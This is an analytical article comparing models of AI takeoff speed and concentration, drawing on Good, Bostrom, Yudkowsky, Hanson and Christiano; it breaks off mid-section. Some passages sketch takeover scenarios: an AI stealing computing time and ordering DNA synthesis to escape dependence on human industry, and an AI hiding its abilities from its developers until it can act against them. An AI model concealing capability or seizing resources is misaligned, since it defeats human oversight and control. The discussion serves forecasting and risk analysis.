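# Models of AI takeoff compared: how fast, and in one system or many

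## What AI takeoff means and how models of it differ

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People who expect one disagree about how long it would take, with estimates ranging from hours to decades. They also disagree about whether the gains would come in a single machine that improves itself, in one company that leaves its rivals behind, or in thousands of systems spread across the economy. Some economists and computer scientists expect no takeoff. The speed and structure of a takeoff would affect how long governments and companies had to react and who controlled the result.

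How fast takeoff happens is a separate question from whether it happens in one system or many. For example, hundreds of competing firms could together double AI's abilities every few months, or a single developer could take thirty years to pull ahead of everyone else.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever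 make. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). That date has passed, but his argument about what would follow does not depend on when the machine arrives.

Three years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched how the process might begin. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. People still dispute Good's assumption that going from ordinary to outstanding intelligence would add little to the cost.

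Good argued that machines could help to improve machines, but he gave no rate because he did not work out how much each round would add or whether the next round would be harder than the last. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives an example of a feedback loop too weak to matter in practice. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than from work that others do on it. Much of the later debate is about how near that point is and how strong the feedback is once AI has passed it.

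### Takeoff and timelines

Timelines forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while takeoff concerns how fast progress goes afterwards. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, covers only timelines. It forecasts when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research, but does not model the later progress to superintelligence.

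A forecaster can be fairly sure about either when AI will automate coding or how fast takeoff will then be, and quite unsure about the other. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the group's forecasters gave a median of about mid-2032 for the full automation of coding, with a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow in under a year and a 60% chance that it would follow in under three. The two forecasts can also move in opposite directions. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates for automated coding slightly closer. It also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the revised model counts the time a company needs to retrain its AI before a software improvement takes effect.

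In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suspects that this distinction explains much of the present disagreement about AI risk. Many people who are not especially worried now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly able as a person, within a few years, but doubt that it will soon transform the physical world. Cotra adds that people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder sort of AGI in mind, and measuring from that milder starting point makes the takeoff look longer. When a takeoff starts and how fast it goes are also not fully independent in practice, since whatever would slow a takeoff would probably also delay its start.

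### Four measures of speed

Matthew Barnett compiled about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. The definitions differ mostly in what they measure.

Bostrom measured takeoff in calendar time, from when a machine is roughly human-level to when it reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Decades would give governments time to respond and let developers test each slightly stronger system before building the next. In a takeoff of a few hours, people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought a fast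 or moderate one more likely. The endpoints of his interval are hard to define. Tobias Baumann has objected that AI will probably overtake people in some fields well before others, so there may be no particular day on which it becomes human-level.

Measuring takeoff by economic growth avoids that problem. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the doubling time could fall to months. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the belief that growth will never reach a very high rate, perhaps 30% a year.

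However, economic output may be a late signal of takeoff. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that the calendar and economic definitions give different results if capabilities leap ahead inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. They therefore treat the speed of capability gains and the speed of adoption as separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, considers growth an overrated measure. Cotra suggests measuring progress in physical technology instead. The baseline is the pace at which human scientists have improved batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years, and the measure is how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year brings once AI does the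 thinking.

Another approach is to look for breaks from an earlier trend. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken on the earlier trend. If a score had been rising by ten points a year and one new system adds fifty, that is about five years of progress at once. Progress without such jumps is continuous, but it can still be extremely fast. The measure depends on which past trend one extends. Someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have been badly wrong about the nineteenth, and would have had to decide whether the Industrial Revolution was a break or part of a longer acceleration.

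A discontinuity can also happen without self-improvement. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. An emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one, so the last step could bring a large jump in abilities even if no AI had helped with the research.

Recent quantitative models mostly use the time between capability milestones. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, focuses on the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project starts later and goes further. Its sequence runs as follows:

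- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI good enough that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
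- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Milestones of this kind are easier to check than "human-level", but a takeoff speed means little unless the reader knows which two milestones it is measured between. For example, Davidson's interval ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins.

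### The same events on four measures

A hypothetical case shows how far the measures can diverge. In January 2030, AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. By January 2036 it can do all of them, and by January 2038 it is far beyond humanity's combined intellect. Its abilities follow their existing trend throughout. People produce a constant 100 units of output a year, and AI adds its own output to theirs. AI's output grows tenfold every year, from 0.2 units at the start of 2034 to 2 at the start of 2035, 20 at the start of 2036 and 200 at the start of 2037.

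Total output therefore rises from just over 100 units to 102, then to 120, and then to 300. The economy grows by a total of 20% over the four years before 2036, then more than doubles during 2036.

| Measure | What happens in the invented case | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time from human-level to strong superintelligence | Two years | Moderate |
| Growth of the economy | No four-year doubling before the one-year doubling | Fast |
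| Breaks from the earlier trend | None | Continuous, or "slow" in one common usage |
| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Six years | No agreed label |

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years but have little effect on economic output until shortly before it dominates that output. Christiano replied with the arithmetic for a simple economy like this, in which AI substitutes perfectly for people. By his test, the dividing line is roughly a tripling of AI output each year, with growth well above that rate giving a fast takeoff and growth below it a slow one. He expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would bring the economic gains forward and make the takeoff slower by the same test.

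Delays in adoption could make the same takeoff fast by one definition and slow by another. If a laboratory's AI went from human-level to superintelligent in a week, but regulators then kept it out of most industries for fifteen years, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast, while an economist might call it slow.

### Structure: how many systems and how many developers

"Concentrated" and "distributed" each have two meanings, and writers on takeoff often don't distinguish between them. The terms can describe the technology, meaning whether general capability sits in a single system or arises from many components that each do a limited job. They can also describe control, meaning whether one developer holds the most advanced capability or many developers hold something comparable.

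All four combinations are possible. A single company might own one general-purpose agent, or thousands of specialised tools, that nobody can match. In the second case, the technology would be distributed but one company would hold the power over it. Dozens of firms could each have a general agent of similar strength, or could trade specialised services with one another so that no firm has the whole set. Foundation models, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, blur the technical distinction between one system and many, since a single trained model can underlie many separate products.

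Discussions of takeoff speed have often also built in an assumption about how many systems or groups would be involved. Christiano's essay contrasts a breakthrough within a small group, which it labels "fast takeoff", with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, kept the two questions more separate. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paragraph and has a separate section on whether an explosion would be local or distributed. A comparison in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* shows why the separation is useful. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky expects one or a few systems to hold the resulting capability, while Christiano expects many to share it. Hanson expects no explosion in that sense, but he still foresees an economy that doubles every few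 weeks or months, with capability widely spread. Even during an explosion, progress could speed up for every project at once, leaving none able to pull far ahead.

A sudden jump favours concentration, because one project will presumably make it first. High fixed costs also reduce the number of competitors, even if progress is smooth. But if AI systems can easily exchange code and knowledge, rivals may soon gain the leader's advantages.

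### The feedback loops and the five views

Good's argument covers any way for AI to help make better AI, and current models distinguish three. In the software feedback loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, so the same chips yield more capable AI. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, so the same factory produces more computing power. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips and build more factories, which increases the total computing power available to run AI.

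The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new buildings or machinery. On the fast view that Cotra describes, this loop alone would be enough to produce vastly superhuman AI within months, and physical technology would change little until afterwards. On the slow view, AI would first have to automate the physical side of its own production, and people outside the industry would see the effects earlier.

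Five views of takeoff combine these answers differently. In Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff, one system in one project improves so quickly that the rest of the world cannot control it. Christiano's continuous takeoff also ends in extremely rapid change, but it passes through visible intermediate stages and involves many systems and firms. In Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence lies in a large set of bounded services, including the service of developing new ones, and the speed of takeoff and the number of owners are left open. Rapid takeoff through automated AI research depends mainly on the software loop inside a leading company. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of it, getting from SAR to ASI can take only months, or the explosion can stall until more computing power arrives. The fifth view is that bottlenecks will keep change gradual, so that a decade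 or more may pass between fully automated research and superintelligence, and the economic effects of AI spread over decades through many firms and institutions.

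## Sudden takeoff by one self-improving system

In a sudden takeoff, one AI project builds a system that can improve its own thinking, and the system soon outdoes the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky has argued for this view since the 2000s. Bostrom defended a more cautious version in *Superintelligence*, and thought a faster takeoff would make it more likely that one project would dominate.

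### How one system would take off

A sudden takeoff needs a system general enough to do useful work on AI design. Below that threshold, self-improvement soon stops producing gains. An optimising compiler, for example, makes programs run faster, but running it on itself repeatedly does not produce an intelligence explosion. A system above the threshold finds a better way to learn or reason and adopts it, which makes it better at finding the next improvement. Because these changes are to software, it can make many of them without waiting for new chip factories.

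Good's argument began with a machine that far surpasses any person at everything. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers this much more than the process needs. As an upper limit he imagines an artificial John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician, running very fast and in parallel. If that system could not build a better AI, people could not either. The true threshold is probably lower, because natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. An AI could therefore start an explosion by being very good at computer science while it was still poor at, say, persuading people. (Drexler denies that fast improvement requires a self-modifying agent of this kind at all.)

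Yudkowsky's typical case starts in a company, a university, a hedge fund or a government. The researchers make a breakthrough, or someone runs an existing design on far more computing power, and the system begins improving itself without levelling off. It may take seconds, days, months or years to reach superintelligence, and it might buy or steal time on other computers in the meantime. At some point it works out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order and uses the results to build molecular machinery, after which it no longer depends on human industry.

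One part of this story, predicting protein structures, has already happened, before any general superintelligence existed. In comments published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky observed that AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding these structures. AlphaFold 2 is specialised and does not redesign itself. However, designing working molecular machines is a much harder problem than predicting protein structures.

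### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asks how much thinking ability an AI gains by using some of it to improve itself. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially.

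Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple illustration and says it is not evidence about AI.

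He describes three possibilities for AI in the same terms:

- **k below 1:** Each further gain costs exponentially more effort. Millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one, and self-improvement fizzles out.
- **k slightly above 1:** AI research behaves like the world economy, in which many people and firms reinvest their gains and growth is exponential but manageable. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, his opponent in a long debate in 2008.
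- **k well above 1, with short rounds:** The first system to get there pulls away from everyone else.

Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff because an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind. Agriculture, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge, speed up or redesign human brains. An AI could do all three to itself. He expects better design to matter most, because no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human.

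Short rounds of self-improvement also favour software over hardware. If an AI improved by 0.1% every hour, with each improvement building on the last, it would be about 6,300 times as capable after a year. It would gain much less by spending that year on a new chip factory that made it 100 times as capable.

Yudkowsky answers the objection that one project could not out-think billions of people by arguing that very little human thought goes into any particular scientific problem. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend decades learning what others already know, share ideas slowly through speech, and work for only part of the day. He suspects that a well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the thinking that remains. This informal estimate is mostly about how inefficient people are, and it does not establish that an early self-improving AI would use its computers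 well.

### The argument from human evolution

The main evidence for large returns comes from human ancestry. Natural selection relies on random mutation and has no foresight, and its methods hardly changed during the evolution of mammals. Yet it produced *Homo sapiens* from an ape-like ancestor in only a few million years. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same gross anatomy. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the one before, the later stages should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

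He draws a second argument from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with fewer cells, and extra thinking were of little benefit, brains would shrink to save energy. They grew instead, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

The mathematics of mutation limits how far the returns can have fallen. In a population of *N*, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to every member, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had become steadily less useful, the brain would have almost stopped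 improving.

Yudkowsky then argues that a self-improving AI would use each gain in intelligence to look for the next one. Evolution became no better at designing brains as brains improved, because it did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation. If a designer of fixed ability could make steady progress, one that kept improving should make accelerating progress.

Yudkowsky accepts that the fossil record doesn't show a rate for any of this. Selection for intelligence probably intensified as human ancestors began to compete more with their brains, so the later gains may have taken more selection than the dates suggest. Humans also have language and much larger populations. Part of their advantage over chimpanzees comes from knowledge built up over generations, and it is hard to say how much comes from better individual brains.

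Christiano's more basic objection is that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence. Chimpanzees gained almost nothing from being good at science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want their systems to be useful and will look for such changes early. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about profit all along would have had a sales department earlier and would not have seen such a jump.

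Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees are of little use because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that no animal evolved to have. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the same brains could also build nuclear plants. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he takes this to show that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI researchers might find such an addition before weaker systems had spread through the economy.

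He concedes part of Christiano's point, that if developers aim for generality, it should grow at least somewhat differently than it did in humans. He also accepts that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, had already produced systems that were broad but shallow, and that this path is more gradual.

Christiano's reply seems to me to weaken the argument about timing the most. Evolution did not select for scientific ability, which could explain why the human jump was so abrupt.

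It leaves open the possibility that small changes in design could produce large gains. Astral Codex Ten likewise concludes that the comparison with chimpanzees should carry little weight.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's argument does not depend on human evolution. He starts from a simple relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither has an agreed unit, so the relation cannot predict a date, but it shows what a fast takeoff would require.

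Suppose first that recalcitrance is constant and that all the effort comes from the AI. An AI that is twice as capable puts in twice the effort and gains ability twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling takes 18 months, ten doublings take 15 years and make the AI about a thousand times as capable.

In Bostrom's second case, recalcitrance falls. People at first supply a constant amount of effort, and the AI's ability doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce this exponential growth only if recalcitrance halves each time ability doubles. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as people do, and its contribution then grows with its ability. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, each doubling takes less time than the last.

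| Doubling | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance, after crossover |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| Second | 18 months | 4.7 months |
| Third | 18 months | 2.7 months |
| Fourth | 18 months | 1.5 months |
| All ten | 15 years | Just under 18 months |

In the case where recalcitrance falls, the formula gives infinite ability at 18 months. Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations and expects physical limits to prevent infinite growth. The same equation can give a very slow takeoff. If recalcitrance doubled with each doubling of ability, and the first doubling of ability took 18 months, the tenth would take 768 years.

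Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. One missing idea might hold AI back until everything else was ready. A system that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries within weeks. An AI's owners could buy more computers and run many more copies. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would probably have used the last two advantages before AI reached human level. An AI would have read most of the internet by then, as today's language models do in training, and a project that benefited from more hardware would have bought it earlier.

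The guide also questions whether effort would grow enough. Bostrom expects a promising AI to attract money and researchers, but many projects attract both without coming to produce most of their own inputs. More funding also does not always speed up progress. Government spending on renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, yet several measures of the technology's progress show surprisingly little sign of it. The guide considers the weakest step in the argument to be the inference that strong growth before the crossover would lead to an explosion or an early crossover.

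*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) places a mathematical limit on the most extreme version of the falling case. Growth can head for infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time, which is the time needed for one round of the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. In Bostrom's example, the last five of the ten doublings take less than a month in total, so they could not happen as five separate rounds if building and testing each new system took a month. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger improvement than the last.

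### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project with such a lead could disable its competitors and form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI.

Whether a project gains this advantage depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the second country followed the first by between one month and five years. If takeoff lasted a few days, even a one-month lead would let the leader finish before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

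A takeoff of intermediate length could still have one winner. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and a rival is six months behind. The two takeoffs overlap by six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, three months before the rival reaches the crossover and its growth becomes explosive.

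This example assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader's advances. Yudkowsky writes that human ancestors drew further and further ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements in one species did not reach the other. Countries, by contrast, can import knowledge, which is why China's economy was growing at about 8% a year when he wrote and richer Australia's at about 3%. AI systems would resemble the separate species if their designs were incompatible and their developers kept secrets, but would resemble the countries if they could easily trade improvements.

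Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected returns large enough to outweigh everything else. He was also impressed by how different the AI designs of the time were, but acknowledged that this might change. Open-source chess programs, whose developers made faster progress by sharing their methods, had already made him take a distributed intelligence explosion more seriously.

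### The world before a sudden takeoff

The sudden view predicts little economic warning, with no period of extraordinary growth in world output that people could notice and respond to. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that his main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...".

He gives several reasons why powerful AI might leave so little trace in the economy. Regulation and slow institutions limit what new technology can do. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval and production take months. Research prototypes may also be far ahead of anything on sale. An AI that wanted to act against its developers would also have reason to hide its abilities until it could succeed. It would wait at 95% concealment but might act at 100%, so a small gain in ability could change its behaviour completely.

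Even steady progress could look sudden from outside. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it, but it transforms society later, in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

This view is hard to test in advance because it predicts ordinary economic growth until just before takeoff. A doubling of world output over four years, with no catastrophe, would count against it. So would a long period in which AI did much of the work of AI research and several developers remained close in capability.

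By 2021 Yudkowsky no longer thought the speed of takeoff made much difference to the danger. He could imagine a limited AI doubling the world economy over four years, but expected a more general system to follow and kill everyone anyway. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, and they call for an international halt to its development. Their central concern is that nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals, which would be a problem whether takeoff lasted several years or a few hours.

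## Continuous takeoff across many firms

Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano both expect many firms to share the gains from AI, with none outgrowing the rest of the world. They disagree about whether AI research will set off an intelligence explosion. Hanson does not expect one. He thinks AI will improve much as industry did, with thousands of firms developing tools and know-how and selling them to one another. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, does expect an intelligence explosion, but he argues that weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time it happens.

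### Hanson on tools and accumulated knowledge

Hanson holds that capability comes mostly from knowing many particular things. An economy runs on millions of facts, skills and tools, each useful for a limited range of jobs, and he expects advanced AI to depend on a similar stock, too large for any single project to build. A company with an excellent program for scheduling deliveries would gain more by selling it and buying the accounting and design software it lacks, so an advance in one place soon raises output in many others. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would have to out-produce the rest of the world using only its own ideas, while its rivals drew on each other's.

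Astral Codex Ten compares this process to the Industrial Revolution. Mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway, and the world changed over some decades with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains, and wrote a book about how they would live. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which in Astral Codex Ten's view probably makes his position less relevant. But his argument about trade requires only that useful knowledge be spread among many firms and reasonably easy to sell, whether or not the AIs are emulations.

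### Growth modes

Hanson's forecast of speed comes from economic history and does not depend on how AI works. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that people lived near subsistence. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output rather than population over such a long span.

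In his model, output grows exponentially at a steady rate for a long time, until a faster way of growing takes over. He calls each way of growing a growth mode, and the three main ones he finds are hunting (or foraging), farming and industry. He combines the modes either by adding their outputs, which is simpler, or by using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, in which the elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. For two modes with outputs *x* and *y*, the CES formula gives a total output of (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

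If *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. If *a* is higher, the modes mostly replace each other, and growth switches sharply to the faster one. If *a* is lower, the modes complement each other and the change is gradual. Hanson's best fit gives an *a* of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labour. It gives 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm equipment.

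| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple addition | Doubling time, CES version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting, from 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming, from about 4800 BC | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode, from 1730 | 58 years | None needed |
| Industry, from 1903 (addition) or 2020 (CES) | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The two figures for industry differ because the CES version places the twentieth century in the middle of a slow transition, when growth was still rising toward its full industrial rate.

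Hanson assumes that the next mode will speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. In his preferred CES version, farming grew about 245 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and hunting grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of these three factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The simple version gives a far wider range, from under three weeks to four years, because it includes two much smaller speed-ups since 1730.

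*Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, forecasts more loosely that the economy should switch to doubling every month or faster within a century or so, and that the switch should take less than five years. In the paper's illustration, the new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

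Hanson is less sure about when this would happen. Depending on what he holds constant from one mode to the next, the CES version gives dates from 1976 to 2120, the earliest of which have passed. He also checked how well each version would have forecast the twentieth century from data up to 1900. The simple version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold because it placed the industrial transition 40 years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, however, was almost the same as the later estimate.

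Three past speed-ups are very few to extrapolate from, and one of them concerns animal brains rather than an economy. The same history could also be one long acceleration without separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post from Christiano's blog, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Hanson tried fitting a hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating. Its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models with separate modes, and it reached infinity in 2004. However, his models have more adjustable parameters, which would improve their fit anyway.

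The most recent doublings fit both readings poorly. After 1975 they took 20 years or more, so growth has neither kept accelerating nor moved towards Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years.

### The 2008 debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected the change to take decades or longer, while Yudkowsky expected it to take a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

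Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how the important insights are distributed. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could account for most of the gain, so one team might have them when no one else did and need little from outside. Hanson thought insights come in small pieces from many places, so each has modest value and other people have most of what any team needs. Someone who accepts Hanson's premise would think a single project about as unlikely to overtake the world as a single workshop was in 1800.

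Yudkowsky also distrusted forecasts that extended economic trends, because human brains had stayed the same throughout the period those trends covered. Astral Codex Ten recounts an example he used against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computing hardware to keep improving at its usual pace even after superintelligence arrived. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still needed a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. This objection applies less to Hanson than to Kurzweil, because Hanson himself forecasts an enormous acceleration, and it doesn't address his claim that many firms would share in it.

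By 2021 Yudkowsky believed that events had gone against Hanson. He wrote in Yudkowsky and Christiano that developments from 2015 to 2020 had supported his side of the debate even more than he had expected. His examples were AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could do many kinds of task. GPT-3 is evidence against the idea that each kind of task needs its own tool. But it learned to do so many tasks by training on a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge fairly well.

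### Christiano's argument from competition

By then Christiano had become the main defender of gradual takeoff. His argument in *Takeoff speeds* is simpler than Hanson's and doesn't depend on a theory of growth modes. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would still be extremely valuable, so people will want to build it as soon as they can, and it will change the world before the better one exists.

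The argument for continuous takeoff depends on competition. Suppose a project could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised $5 billion to train a weaker AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for those six months. Christiano makes the same argument about military power. If a very advanced AI would let its owner defeat everyone else, a rival could have gotten ahead earlier by spending less on a weaker one. A project could therefore make a sudden leap only if its competitors had overlooked a very profitable opportunity.

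He applies this reasoning to several possible causes of a jump. If generality makes AI useful, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, so general AI will first appear in a weak form. If AI can improve itself, AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is great at it. Deployment delays should also shrink gradually, since AI between today's systems and very powerful ones should take an intermediate time to deploy.

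The argument assumes that a slightly worse version of a product is only a little less useful, which is true of most products but perhaps not all. It also assumes that investors can see the opportunity and that several developers have the skill to take it.

### The doubling test

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He predicts that this will happen, and the prediction could be tested against economic statistics. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

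At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. An eight-year doubling needs growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, a two-year doubling about 41% and a one-year doubling 100%. Output could also double in four years if it grew 3% a year for two years and then 37% a year for two years, so the period of obviously extraordinary growth could be as short as two years and still meet the test.

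AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked whether the economy had always behaved this way. For every doubling in its historical estimates, it looked for an earlier one that had taken no more than four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC, not long after farming became dominant in Hanson's model. The estimates for that period are very rough, but the exception fits Hanson's finding that the change to farming was sharp.

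Hanson's own next mode would probably count as a fast takeoff by this test. If the economy's doubling time fell from a couple of decades to a month in under five years, the economy would hardly have time for a complete four-year doubling along the way. The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, not how many firms are involved.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff still ends in an intelligence explosion, and "slow" describes only the approach to it. In the 2021 exchange he described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. The pace might then double again in six months, and again in three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. In practice something would stop them, such as the time it takes to train a new system. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

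### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote comments on *Takeoff speeds* and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. He accepted that slightly worse systems would come first but denied that their effects would be only slightly smaller. He argued that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. He also argued that no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas had 10% of its market value, and that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before it and handled a tenth of the transactions.

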